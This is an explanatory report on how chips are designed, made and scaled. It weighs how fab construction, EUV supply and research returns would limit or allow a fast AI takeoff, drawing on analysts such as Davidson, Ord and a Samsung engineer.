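# Why chip hardware is slow to accelerate, and what that means for AI takeoff speed

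## How AI chips are made and what counts as hardware progress

Modern AI systems run on specialised processors, housed by the thousand in data centres. The supply of those processors limits how large a system a developer can train and how many copies of it can run at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centres as a bet that computing power will remain important.

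If AI made computing power vastly more valuable than it is today, or if AI systems took over the research that improves chips, the time needed to produce more computing power would affect *takeoff speed*, meaning how quickly AI goes from automating a modest share of human cognitive work to automating all of it and beyond. New hardware that arrives within months can contribute to a takeoff already under way, but if it takes years, the takeoff must either wait for it or run on existing chips.

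Researchers define the start and end of a takeoff differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if AI went from human-level intelligence to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say this is now very unlikely, partly because training a new leading model takes about three months. They suggest measuring the transition by AI research alone. It begins when adding 1% more AI workers would speed up AI progress a tenth as much as adding 1% more human researchers, and ends when it would speed up progress more than nine tenths as much. They write that the transition, measured this way, could last anywhere from months to decades.

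### From design to data centre

A chip starts as a design. NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI processors, is a *fabless* company, meaning it designs chips and pays other firms to make them. AMD works the same way, and large cloud companies such as Alphabet and Amazon also have teams that design AI chips. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consultancy BCG and the American chipmakers' trade association SIA, estimates that a complex modern chip takes a team of hundreds of engineers several years to design. Yet NVIDIA told investors in its report for the quarter to April 2026 that it aims to complete new data-centre systems every year. If each design takes several years, NVIDIA can keep to that schedule only by working on several generations at once.

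The next step is to make a set of *masks*, plates that each hold the pattern for one layer of the chip. A lithography machine uses light to print each pattern on a silicon wafer with a photosensitive coating. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the machine's optics shrink the image and that, after each print, the wafer moves slightly so the machine can print another copy beside the last.

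The printing happens in a *fab*, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Fabs that work under contract for chip designers are called foundries, and the most important one for AI is the Taiwanese company TSMC. The *Business* section of NVIDIA's annual report for fiscal 2026 lists TSMC and Samsung as the foundries it uses. TSMC puts the combined capacity of its six largest fabs at more than 13 million wafers as of 2025, though that total includes decades-old processes as well as the newest.

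On each wafer, the fab repeats one cycle many times. It coats the surface, prints a pattern, etches away the areas that the pattern leaves open, and implants ions that change how the silicon conducts. A similar cycle lays down the metal wiring. BCG and SIA count between 400 and 1,400 steps in all. The average wafer takes about 12 weeks, and a wafer on an advanced process takes 14 to 20. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which must line up to within nanometres. The layers with the smallest features need an *EUV machine*, a lithography tool that prints with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025). Older deep-ultraviolet machines print the other layers.

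Chips take weeks to make because their layers are added one after another. Around 2016, TSMC's goal was one day per layer, according to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. At that pace, a chip with 100 layers spends 14 weeks in the fab. Extra machines let a fab process more wafers at once, but they do much less to shorten the time each wafer takes. So even a fab with spare capacity needs three to five months to fill a new order for advanced chips.

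A *node* is a generation of manufacturing process. Node names such as 3 nm and 2 nm once gave the size of a transistor's gate in nanometres. They are now mostly labels, though a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area. The newest nodes are called the *leading edge*. AI processors can be made on slightly older nodes. For example, TSMC produced its first wafer of NVIDIA's Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025 using a 4 nm process, two generations behind its 2 nm process (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

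*Yield* is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, and a wafer holds only about a hundred large processors, so each failure is expensive. If 50 out of 100 chips work at first and 80 work a year later, the fab produces 60% more usable chips from the same number of wafers. Low yield can also reduce a chip designer's profits. In the second quarter of NVIDIA's fiscal year 2025, low-yielding Blackwell material reduced the company's profit margin.

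The *ramp* is the period in which a finished fab raises its output and yield to full volume. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC is ramping its 2 nm node at three facilities at once, which is rare, and aims to start mass production at five within the first year. TSMC expects first-year capacity to be 45% higher than that of its earlier 3 nm process.

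After the last layer is finished, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into single chips. To be useful to an AI developer, a processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. This is *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of 8 or 12 layers of memory chips stacked on a base chip, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. They or their contractors normally stack, package and test the memory before it is joined to the processor, according to mkwsemiconductors' *Five Fun HBM Facts*. New generations of memory also take a long time to reach mass production. TrendForce, a market-research firm, reported that SK hynix shipped its first 12-layer samples of HBM4 in March 2025 and planned mass production for the second half of 2026.

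*Advanced packaging* joins processor and memory into one unit. NVIDIA relies on a TSMC technique called CoWoS. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S* reported that the Arizona wafers would have to go to Taiwan for this step before the product was finished. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the final systems. One Blackwell system connects 72 AI processors and 36 conventional ones in a liquid-cooled design.

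The last step is to install the systems in a data centre with its building, cooling and electricity ready. Power can take longer to arrange than the chips. NVIDIA tells investors that expanding energy capacity takes years and that a shortage of any one component can hold up the sale of others. It has also faced lead times of more than 12 months for some supplies. This is far longer than a wafer spends in the fab and reflects how scarce capacity can be elsewhere in the supply chain.

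### Better chips and more chips

*Hardware progress* here means growth in available computing power, which can come from better chips or more chips. The usual measure of *chip quality* is FLOP per dollar, the number of arithmetic operations a dollar of hardware buys. *Chip production* is the number of chips the industry makes.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on 250,000 processors. If a new design doubles FLOP per dollar, the same $10 billion buys twice the computing power, possibly with no more wafers, memory stacks or racks than before. If FLOP per dollar doesn't improve, the developer can still double its computing power by buying 500,000 processors for $20 billion, but suppliers then have to provide the wafers, memory, packaging and electricity for another 250,000.

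The delays also differ. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fabs can start printing a new design within weeks, although printing a large number of chips takes many months more. Existing fabs soon limit how far production can rise, and new ones take years to build.

Improving chip quality is not always the quick route, though. An improvement may be a new design for an existing process, or it may be a new generation of lithography machine, which fabs must install before they can print chips with it. BCG and SIA put the average time from a research paper on a new technique to widespread commercial manufacturing at 10 to 15 years. EUV lithography took almost four decades from its first demonstrations to reach that stage. Any single figure for the delay in improving chip quality is therefore an average over very different kinds of work.

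The two routes also overlap in places. Higher yield gives a fab more chips to sell, which looks like production, and lowers the cost of each chip, which looks like quality. Davidson and colleagues classify such cases by the type of work involved. They count research and design as *chip technology*, and building and running factories as production.

FLOP per dollar has its own weakness because it depends on prices as well as technology. In the quarter to April 2026, NVIDIA's cost of revenue was about 25% of its sales. If the company had sold everything at cost, its customers would have got roughly four times as much computing power per dollar from the same chips. This matters little over a decade or more, but over a year or two, a change in profit margins can be mistaken for a change in technology, in either direction.

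### Output, stock and growth rates

AI developers train and run their systems on the *installed stock*, the total computing power of all the chips in use. An improvement in chip quality or production affects the stock only through new chips, so the stock responds later and more weakly than yearly output does.

The length of the delay depends on how large a year's output is compared with the installed stock. An industry might have 10 million chips installed and add 10 million more each year. With steady output, it has 20 million after one year. If output doubles overnight, it has 30 million, which is 50% more. Doubling the quality of every new chip instead would give the same gain in computing power. The gain reaches 75% after three years and approaches 100% only as the old chips become a small part of the total. If the industry started with 50 million chips and made 10 million a year, doubling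 output would give a first-year gain of just 17%.

AI hardware has lately been closer to the first industry. Davidson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had doubled about every 12 months, and they infer that the industry needs about a year to make as many chips as it has ever made. Revenue is a rough measure of chip numbers, since it also rises with prices. The pace had barely changed a year later, with NVIDIA's data-centre revenue growing 92% in the year to April 2026. Marciniak (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI processors lose value quickly as more efficient generations replace them. The useful stock of chips is therefore smaller than the total sold.

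Forecasters often express hardware trends as *continuous* growth rates, which work like interest that compounds at every instant. After t years, a quantity that grows at a continuous rate g is e^(gt) times its starting size, so it doubles in ln 2 / g years, or about 0.69 divided by the rate. At 22% a year it doubles in about 3.2 years, and at 40% in about 21 months.

These are continuous growth rates, which are lower than the year-on-year figures in company reports for the same growth. A continuous rate of 22% makes a quantity about 25% larger after twelve months, and 40% makes it about 49% larger. NVIDIA's 92% rise corresponds to a continuous rate of 65% and a doubling time of about 13 months.

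The convention is useful because continuous rates add. If FLOP per dollar grew at 22% and spending on chips at 40%, the computing power that buyers acquired each year would grow at 62% and double in a little over 13 months. Under this convention, *acceleration* means a rise in the growth rate itself, for instance from 22% to 40%. If FLOP per dollar doubles every three years for decades, hardware improves enormously without accelerating.

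AI might make that rate jump by raising demand for chips or by doing chip research, but the jump could be limited because the industry needs a lot of capital, relies on physical experiments, and tends to invest only after demand has risen. Forecasters disagree about how much each of these would slow progress.

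## Three views on whether chips will slow an AI takeoff

Forecasters broadly agree that a new fab takes years to build. They disagree about what would happen to hardware if AI could do most of the chip industry's office work, or all of its research. Some think growth would barely change. Others expect a steep rise after a delay of some years. A third group thinks AI could advance rapidly before the first new fab opened, because developers can run better software on chips they already own.

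The same person can hold more than one of these views. The Samsung engineer who makes the most concrete case for slow hardware also accepts that software might produce a takeoff in under a year. Tom Davidson has co-written work on both hardware feedback and takeoff through software alone.

### Hardware stays slow

The engineer develops AI models for manufacturing at a Samsung fab in the United States. In a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, he imagined that from tomorrow AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The trade association SEMI had projected that leading-edge capacity (7 nm and below) would grow 14% a year. He estimated that such AI would raise this to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years, and raise growth for chipmaking as a whole from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%.

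Both ranges come from multiplying the old rate by 1.2 and 1.3. With AI that could replace every office worker in the industry, the world would have only about 8 to 11% more leading-edge capacity after three years than without it.

He thinks AI could make the work of a fab's engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster and greatly speed up construction planning and technician training. But a fab also needs EUV machines. By most accounts he found, each takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in the fab, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. Even if AI took over all of ASML's design and planning, the company would still depend on specialised suppliers, who would have to grind more optics and expand their own factories.

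A new process also needs trials. Leading-edge fabs have historically spent one to two years running wafers, finding out why chips fail, adjusting the process and trying again. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when the fab is running a thousand wafers a day. AI could analyse each run much faster, but it couldn't make the wafers come out sooner. Suppose a run takes four months and engineers need another month to work out what went wrong. If AI cuts that month to an hour, the fab can complete five trials in the time it used to need for four.

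Some of the remaining delays are simply waiting time. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before certain faults show up.

Humanoid robots wouldn't change his estimate much. Advanced fabs already process wafers automatically, and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. Technicians are in short supply, but entry-level training takes only 8 to 10 weeks, so he doesn't think the shortage is the main constraint. Fabs would also test the robots for months before trusting them, because a robot that put the wrong seal in an expensive machine could cause enormous losses.

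He is 70 to 80% confident in this analysis of the bottlenecks, but much less confident in his assumptions about what such an AI could do. He calls the 20 to 30% figure "ultimately a guess", based on his own experience and what he has read about how long fabs take to expand. He does not calculate it from the obstacles he lists. He also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. His list of obstacles therefore deserves more weight than the figure.

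He names five things that would change his mind:

- simulations that predict yield accurately without running wafers
- growth in ASML's output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years
- a way to bring concrete to full strength in hours
- a different method of printing chips that needs no EUV machines and that manufacturers could scale up quickly
- examples from other complex industries, such as aerospace or pharmaceuticals, in which automation removed the need for physical trial and error

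Several of these are inventions. An AI that works like a very fast office worker might not make them, but a more capable one might. His estimate is therefore most useful for the early part of a takeoff. It also covers only the number of wafers, so it wouldn't change if a better chip design got twice the computing power from the same wafer.

An older essay, by a writer who goes by Muireall, makes a similar case from the history of the industry. Muireall worked on it in May 2023 for the AI Worldviews Contest, in which Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaking foundation, offered $225,000 in prizes for new considerations that might change its views on AI timelines and risk.

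The essay starts from the fact that engineers have for decades designed new chips on computers that contain the previous generation, and better computers allow better designs. This is the kind of feedback loop that is supposed to make AI progress explode. It has helped the chip industry grow faster than the world economy over that time, but the growth has never become explosive, meaning that the growth rate has not kept climbing. The industry is also about as mature as any, and has already optimised its processes close to physical limits. Anyone who expects the same loop to accelerate now needs to explain what has changed.

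Muireall gives no growth rate but lists several reasons progress could stay slow. Some physical steps have to happen one after another, and theory is often a poor substitute for experiment. In hardware, a new method typically starts as a small experiment, and firms scale it up several years later, at some expense and some risk of failure. A million extra AI researchers would have plenty of ideas but would still have to wait for those experiments. AI companies might also earn too little from their models to pay for the largest projects. Muireall is sceptical of growth models like Davidson's and has asked what speeding up hardware research tenfold or more would even look like.

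Like the engineer, Muireall would soften their position if simulation improved enough. One sign would be AI making microscopic physical simulation orders of magnitude easier and far more accurate. Another would be practical robots that navigate and handle objects reliably.

The essay acknowledges a gap in the historical argument. In the past, better chips made engineers more productive, but companies still had to hire the engineers. AI might replace much more of their labour. If it did, companies could add researchers by adding chips, which the industry has never been able to do.

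### Hardware speeds up after a delay

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to improve AI through three feedback loops. In the *software loop*, AI finds better algorithms, training methods and data. In the *chip technology loop*, AI improves chips by doing the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots build and run the fabs and do all the work of supplying them, including mining the raw materials.

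Each loop has a built-in delay. The paper also estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 or 13 orders of magnitude |
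| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into fabs and print enough chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude |

Acceleration here means that each advance in AI takes less time than the one before. Whether the two research loops accelerate depends on the *returns to research*, r, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Cumulative research input is all the research effort spent on a technology so far. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough AI research to make the next improvement come sooner.

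For software, Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2, but the plausible range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Their 50% chance of acceleration reflects that uncertainty. They are more confident about chip technology because past chip research has produced such large gains. For chip production, they argue that if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and fabs, twice as many robots can build twice as much. If AI also improves the robots, output more than doubles. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops.

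They describe these numbers as very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The figures are also the chance that a loop accelerates at some point, possibly long after it starts. The Samsung engineer could therefore be right about the next three years even if the 80% estimate for chip production is correct.

The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. In three years, a software loop with a three-month delay can complete 12 rounds, while a production loop with a three-year delay completes one. If each software round made AI 20% more efficient, the total gain would be about ninefold. The single round of fab building would have to increase chip output ninefold to match it.

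Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in roughly the same order. Software research comes first because it is entirely virtual and AI companies have all the data on how they do it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and because researchers have to test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots.

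They answer the case for slow hardware by arguing that the delays themselves can shrink. The software loop would produce more capable AI, which could then look for quicker ways to build fabs. Some research, such as basic materials science, might stay slow, but they think it contributes only a small part of progress. The engineer would probably reply that nobody has yet found a way to do months of wafer processing in days, and that faster analysis doesn't provide one.

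Physical limits are unlikely to stop hardware progress early. Davidson and colleagues measure the remaining room for improvement in *effective compute*, which counts a software improvement as if it were extra hardware. They think today's type of chip could improve about a hundredfold (two orders of magnitude), which would take more than 17 years if FLOP per dollar grew 30% a year. To improve by all six orders of magnitude, chips would have to approach Landauer's limit, a physical minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. That would require technologies that don't yet exist in any fab, so the delay for most of the remaining improvement in chip technology may be closer to the 10 to 15 years that BCG and SIA give for new techniques than to the "many months" in the table.

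Energy sets the limit on chip production. The figure of five orders of magnitude applies if people capture energy only on Earth. Capturing the sun's entire output from space would add about nine more.

Davidson and colleagues describe three plausible ways for this to unfold:

- In a gradual scenario, progress doesn't accelerate until all three loops are running. It begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.
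- In a bumpy scenario, software improves very quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows. Hardware takes over later, and its loops start slowly.
- In a rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI shortens the hardware delays so much that progress never noticeably slows.

The delays matter most in the first two. In the bumpy scenario, several years might pass between the end of the software boom and the arrival of enough new chips to continue it.

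*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, claims that the hardware loop has stronger evidence behind it than the algorithmic one. In its account, AI companies use roughly half of their chips to train models and half to run them. If they double their chips, they can run twice as many copies, which might earn almost twice as much. They can also train better models, so each copy earns more. They then spend the extra revenue on more chips.

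The author finds some support for this in recent growth. Leading AI companies have increased their computing power by about three to four times a year, while their revenue has grown four to five times. The incentive to invest could become much larger. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and can do the work of an office worker, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would then have good reason to put trillions of dollars into chips.

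This is good evidence that demand for chips could keep growing, but weaker evidence that supply could keep up. 80,000 Hours argues that investment in chips pays off because the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold between 1971 and 2011 while investment rose only 18-fold, but that 18-fold rise was in research effort. A company that doubles its order for chips spends most of the money on more of the same chips and doesn't double the research that goes into them. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that growth gets harder as the industry gets bigger. AI data centres use about 1% of the world's electricity, and if that doubled every year, they would need more than today's supply within seven years.

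80,000 Hours therefore expects the hardware loop to take between 5 and 20 years to transform the economy, while the software loop might need only months. Even the hardware loop would be very fast by historical standards. The article describes GATE, an economic model by the research group Epoch AI. The model starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. Under its default assumptions, world output doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after 15.

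### Takeoff on existing chips

The argument that an AI takeoff would not have to wait for new chips starts with how many AI researchers the existing chips could run. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, the chips a single leading developer already has available could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies employ thousands.

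These AI researchers could also use their discoveries quickly. Developers can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues focus on software for this reason.

AI already does a growing part of the work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI did by itself, with only broad human supervision, grew from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These are the company's own measurements, and they show AI's share of tasks, not how much faster the work gets done. Still, they suggest that full automation of AI research is no longer a purely theoretical possibility.

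*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a test for a software-driven explosion: progress must accelerate even if the supply of chips and the number of human researchers stay the same. It also separates two ways AI can speed up its own research. AI can get more research out of each unit of computing power, or it can learn to do a larger share of the research tasks. Earlier models combined everything into one measure of efficiency, which the paper describes as implausible for AI research.

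The efficiency route is easier to show with numbers. Suppose a developer's chips can run one million AI researchers, and those researchers find a way to halve the computing power each needs. The same chips can now run two million. If the next halving is less than twice as hard to find, the two million will find it in less time than the original million took to find the previous one.

With a fixed number of chips, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. In a simple model where AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last if r is 0.8, the same time if r is 1, about 11% less time if r is 1.2, and about 28% less if r is 1.9.

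Chan and colleagues cite research by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

They also respond to the point that chips have long helped to make better chips without causing an explosion. In the past, people did most of the work of designing chips, so better tools had a limited effect. They argue that this time might be different because AI would do more of the work. If a tool becomes infinitely fast, the whole job takes only 10% less time if the tool does 10% of the work, but gets done ten times faster if it does 90%.

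This is a good reply to Muireall about software, but it is less convincing about hardware. Much of the remaining time in a fab goes into processing wafers and installing machines, and AI would still have to wait for both even if it did all the research.

Software research also has delays and limits. Chan and colleagues name four: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a leading model can take three months or more. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say there is no direct evidence on how far slow processes such as training would hold back progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise concludes that an explosion may not follow if research has diminishing returns or part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck.

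The philosopher Toby Ord gives another reason for caution. In the simple model, any r above 1 leads to infinite progress by a fixed date. If r were 1.9 and the first doubling took six months, the date would be about 21 months away. Nobody expects infinite progress, but the equation is unrealistic even before that date because it assumes that every improvement feeds back into research instantly.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces this with a loop in which each round takes some time, which he calls the *generation time*. If a round can never take less than three months, there can be at most four rounds a year, each with a finite gain. Progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

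He illustrates the idea with a thought experiment about chips by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI now runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. After four years, computers would be infinitely fast. Ord points out that real chip progress has needed more and more researchers and capital, and that practical constraints limit how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips. An advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, and doubling the AI's thinking speed doesn't halve that time.

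The same reasoning suggests that software can improve faster than hardware, because both loops have a minimum time but the software loop's is much shorter. Even a long training run takes only about as long as a single batch of advanced wafers, and developers can improve an existing model after training without starting again. We therefore can't rule out a takeoff just because fabs are slow, though this doesn't prove that software alone is enough for one.

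### Five questions that divide the views

The Samsung engineer and Davidson and colleagues both expect new fabs to take years. They differ on how much AI could shorten that time and how much hardware could speed up afterward. If software alone produces a takeoff, the answers matter mainly for how far it goes, but if the software loop stalls, they determine how long the next stage takes to arrive. The two sides disagree on five questions.

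1. How fast can chip production double? At 14% a year, leading-edge capacity doubles in a little over five years. At the engineer's highest rate of 18.2%, it still takes about four. Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff has its own estimate of how quickly output could grow if demand soared, and a much shorter doubling time would undermine the case for slow hardware.

2. How late does investment come? A fab that takes three years to build arrives in three years only if someone orders it today. If chipmakers wait until they are sure that demand will last, the delay is longer. If they build ahead of demand, part of the delay may be over before a takeoff begins.

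3. How much of AI's recent growth has it borrowed from other chip users? 80,000 Hours reports that the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year, while the engineer starts from 14% growth in leading-edge capacity. Both can be right if AI is taking over capacity that used to make chips for phones and computers. But this can't continue for long. If AI started with a tenth of leading-edge capacity and kept doubling its use, it would need almost all of it by the fourth year.

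4. How far does chip research depend on physical trials? The engineer and Muireall think that experiments set the pace. Davidson and colleagues put more weight on design and other work that AI can do without a laboratory. Accurate simulation would help their case, since researchers could then test many more ideas without using a fab.

5. What does extra research money buy? Past research has made chips enormously better, but the industry has had to keep spending more to maintain the pace. AI could provide far more research effort than any company could hire. How much hardware would improve as a result depends on whether returns remain high as chips approach physical limits, and on whether AI researchers are useful without a matching increase in laboratories and equipment.

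## How quickly chip production can double

A chipmaker whose fabs are full can raise output much further only by building more fabs and filling them with machines. How quickly production can double therefore depends on how much fabs and machines cost, how long they take to build and install, and how fast their suppliers can grow.

### What a fab costs

In 2021, BCG and SIA estimated that a fab for advanced processors or memory cost about $20 billion, including land, building and equipment. TSMC's recent plans suggest a similar or somewhat higher figure. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said this would probably pay for four or more fabs. That averages at most $25 billion each. The total includes packaging plants, which need less capital, so a leading-edge wafer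 fab may cost more than this average.

Chipmaking tools typically make up 70 to 80% of the cost of a leading-edge fab, and the building and its cleanroom account for most of the rest. A chipmaker can therefore put up a building early at modest cost and wait to buy the tools until it is sure of its orders.

Fabs have become steadily more expensive. *Rock's law* is a rule of thumb that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. If the BCG and SIA figure had followed the rule, a fab would cost about $48 billion today, roughly twice the Arizona average. But fabs vary greatly in size, and part of the historical rise came from building bigger ones. The speed of expansion depends more on the cost of each extra wafer than on the cost of each fab.

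TSMC spent $101 billion on buildings and equipment in the three years to 2025. The chip industry site SemiWiki puts the 2025 spending at $40 to 41 billion. TSMC first budgeted $52 to 56 billion for 2026, then raised that to $60 to 64 billion in July. Wei said the main reason was rising demand, but he also mentioned that tools had become more expensive, so some of the increase will buy no extra capacity.

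TSMC hadn't changed its capital spending budget by mid-October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). To meet it, TSMC would need to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, compared with $13.84 billion in the third, since Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts spending for the first nine months at $40.64 billion.

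*Capital intensity* is capital expenditure as a share of sales. TSMC's quarterly results and its forecast for the last quarter add up to about $176 billion in sales for 2026. That puts its capital intensity at 34 to 36%, compared with about 33% in 2025. Capital expenditure rose by roughly half, but sales rose almost as fast.

This ratio limits how fast a foundry can grow. Suppose a foundry needs $1 of plant for each $1 of yearly sales, and 15% of its plant wears out or becomes outdated every year. To double in four years, it has to grow by 19% a year, so it must spend 34% of its sales on new and replacement plant, which is close to what TSMC spends. To double in one year, it would have to spend 115% of its sales, even if suppliers charged nothing extra for speed. TSMC's operating profit is about 60% of its sales, so it would need outside money to double that fast.

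### From construction to full output

On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it takes two to three years to build a new fab and another one to two years to ramp it up. A new fab therefore reaches full output three to five years after construction starts. In July, Wei said that developing a new process, building the capacity for it and ramping it up takes five to seven years.

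TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows how much of the time needed to bring a fab into production comes after the building is finished. Construction was complete by April 2026, but the company didn't expect volume production until the second half of 2027. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on TSMC's October earnings call, the company was still moving in and installing tools that month and had narrowed the target to the third quarter of 2027. Even if TSMC meets that target, volume production will start at least 14 months after construction ended, and output will still have to ramp up.

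Some fabs seem to take less time. In April, TSMC announced a 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, that would start production in the first half of 2027, at most 15 months later. In October, it announced another there that would start in the first half of 2028, at most 21 months later. But TSMC may have started work well before the announcements, and it already had staff and suppliers at the site. The dates are also for the start of production, not full output.

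Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the paper behind the economic model described earlier, cites a study by VerWey of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020. The average time from construction to production ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. Most of these fabs were simpler than today's, and the figures exclude the ramp. Wei's figure of two to three years for a leading-edge fab is therefore plausible, though he had a reason to stress the difficulty because an analyst had just asked him about a new competitor.

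A chipmaker can get some extra output while new fabs are under construction. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips, sharing capacity between neighbouring nodes, and trying to get more wafers from existing machines. It also plans to close two old small-wafer fabs and use the space for leading-edge work. Most of these measures can't be repeated for long, because a tool that moves to 3 nm no longer makes 5 nm chips, and TSMC has a limited number of old fabs to close.

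### The machines and people behind a fab

A fab can't make leading-edge chips without EUV machines. The Samsung engineer gave two conflicting figures for ASML's output of these machines. The plausible one is 65 a year, since ASML reported selling 53 in 2023 and 44 in 2024.

ASML's output of EUV machines limits how quickly chip production can grow. As a rough calculation, suppose chipmakers have 300 machines and ASML delivers 60 a year. If each machine keeps printing the same number of wafers, capacity that depends on EUV takes five years to double. If ASML raises its output by 20% a year, doubling takes a little under four years. If ASML instead delivered 200 machines a year, it would take 18 months. Improvements that let each machine print more wafers would shorten all three times.

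ASML can expand, but not immediately. In July 2026, an analyst on TSMC's call said that ASML had just announced an increase in EUV capacity for 2028. ASML's suppliers also have to expand, including Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for EUV machines, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers that power the light source. Expansion takes longer if each company waits for a firm order from the next, because their delays then add up instead of overlapping.

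TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in July that the company plans with its toolmakers well in advance and foresees no bottlenecks to its expansion. This is some evidence against the engineer's emphasis on EUV machines. But TSMC made those plans knowing how many machines it could get, so they don't show that toolmakers could support an expansion twice as large. TSMC could also get enough machines while its competitors go short.

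Less well-known equipment can also cause delays. Wei said that testers, the machines that check finished chips, were in short supply because some customers' products needed more testing than before. TSMC moved money to whichever step was holding up production. AI buyers would find it hard to remove every bottleneck in advance, because a new product can create another.

In April 2026, an analyst suggested that a lack of cleanroom space was slowing TSMC down. Wei replied that the company was speeding up both construction and tool purchases. Cleanrooms are easier to build ahead of time than EUV machines because they account for much less of the cost and don't depend on a single supplier.

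Skilled workers are harder to add quickly. TSMC ramps its newest process in Taiwan first because the factory has to work closely with the research staff. Wei also said experience in Arizona had made the company more confident about expanding there. Both comments suggest that a new site needs people who have ramped a process before, and a chipmaker can spread those people over only a limited number of sites.

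### Davidson's estimate of 22% a year

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff includes a "wake up" moment, when governments and large companies realise that AI could soon earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He assumes that they then invest as fast as they can. From that point, the supply of computing power is limited by how quickly the industry can design better chips and make more of them, rather than by willingness to pay.

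After comparing several growth rates, he estimates that the number of chips made would then grow at a continuous rate of about 22% a year, doubling in a little over three years. He would be surprised by a rate below 10% (doubling in seven years) or above 40% (doubling in 21 months).

| Comparison | Continuous growth rate | Range he took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the whole chip industry | 6–18% | 5–20% |
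| TSMC's sales | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | Mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Fab construction, at two to five years | 14–35% | 10–25% |

He gave the first comparison the least weight because weak demand often limits the growth of the whole industry. The midpoints of the other three ranges average just under 22%.

TSMC's growth is a more useful guide to how fast production can grow, because the company can take customers and staff from rivals and so is less limited by weak demand. Its sales grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year from 2019 to 2021. Davidson checked whether TSMC was just charging more for the same output. Its capital expenditure was on course to grow 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, which suggested that it was adding capacity. But its workforce had grown only 8% a year, and he doubted that output could grow 30% a year for long unless hiring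 sped up. The whole industry might also grow more slowly than TSMC, because companies that hire from each other don't add to the industry's workforce.

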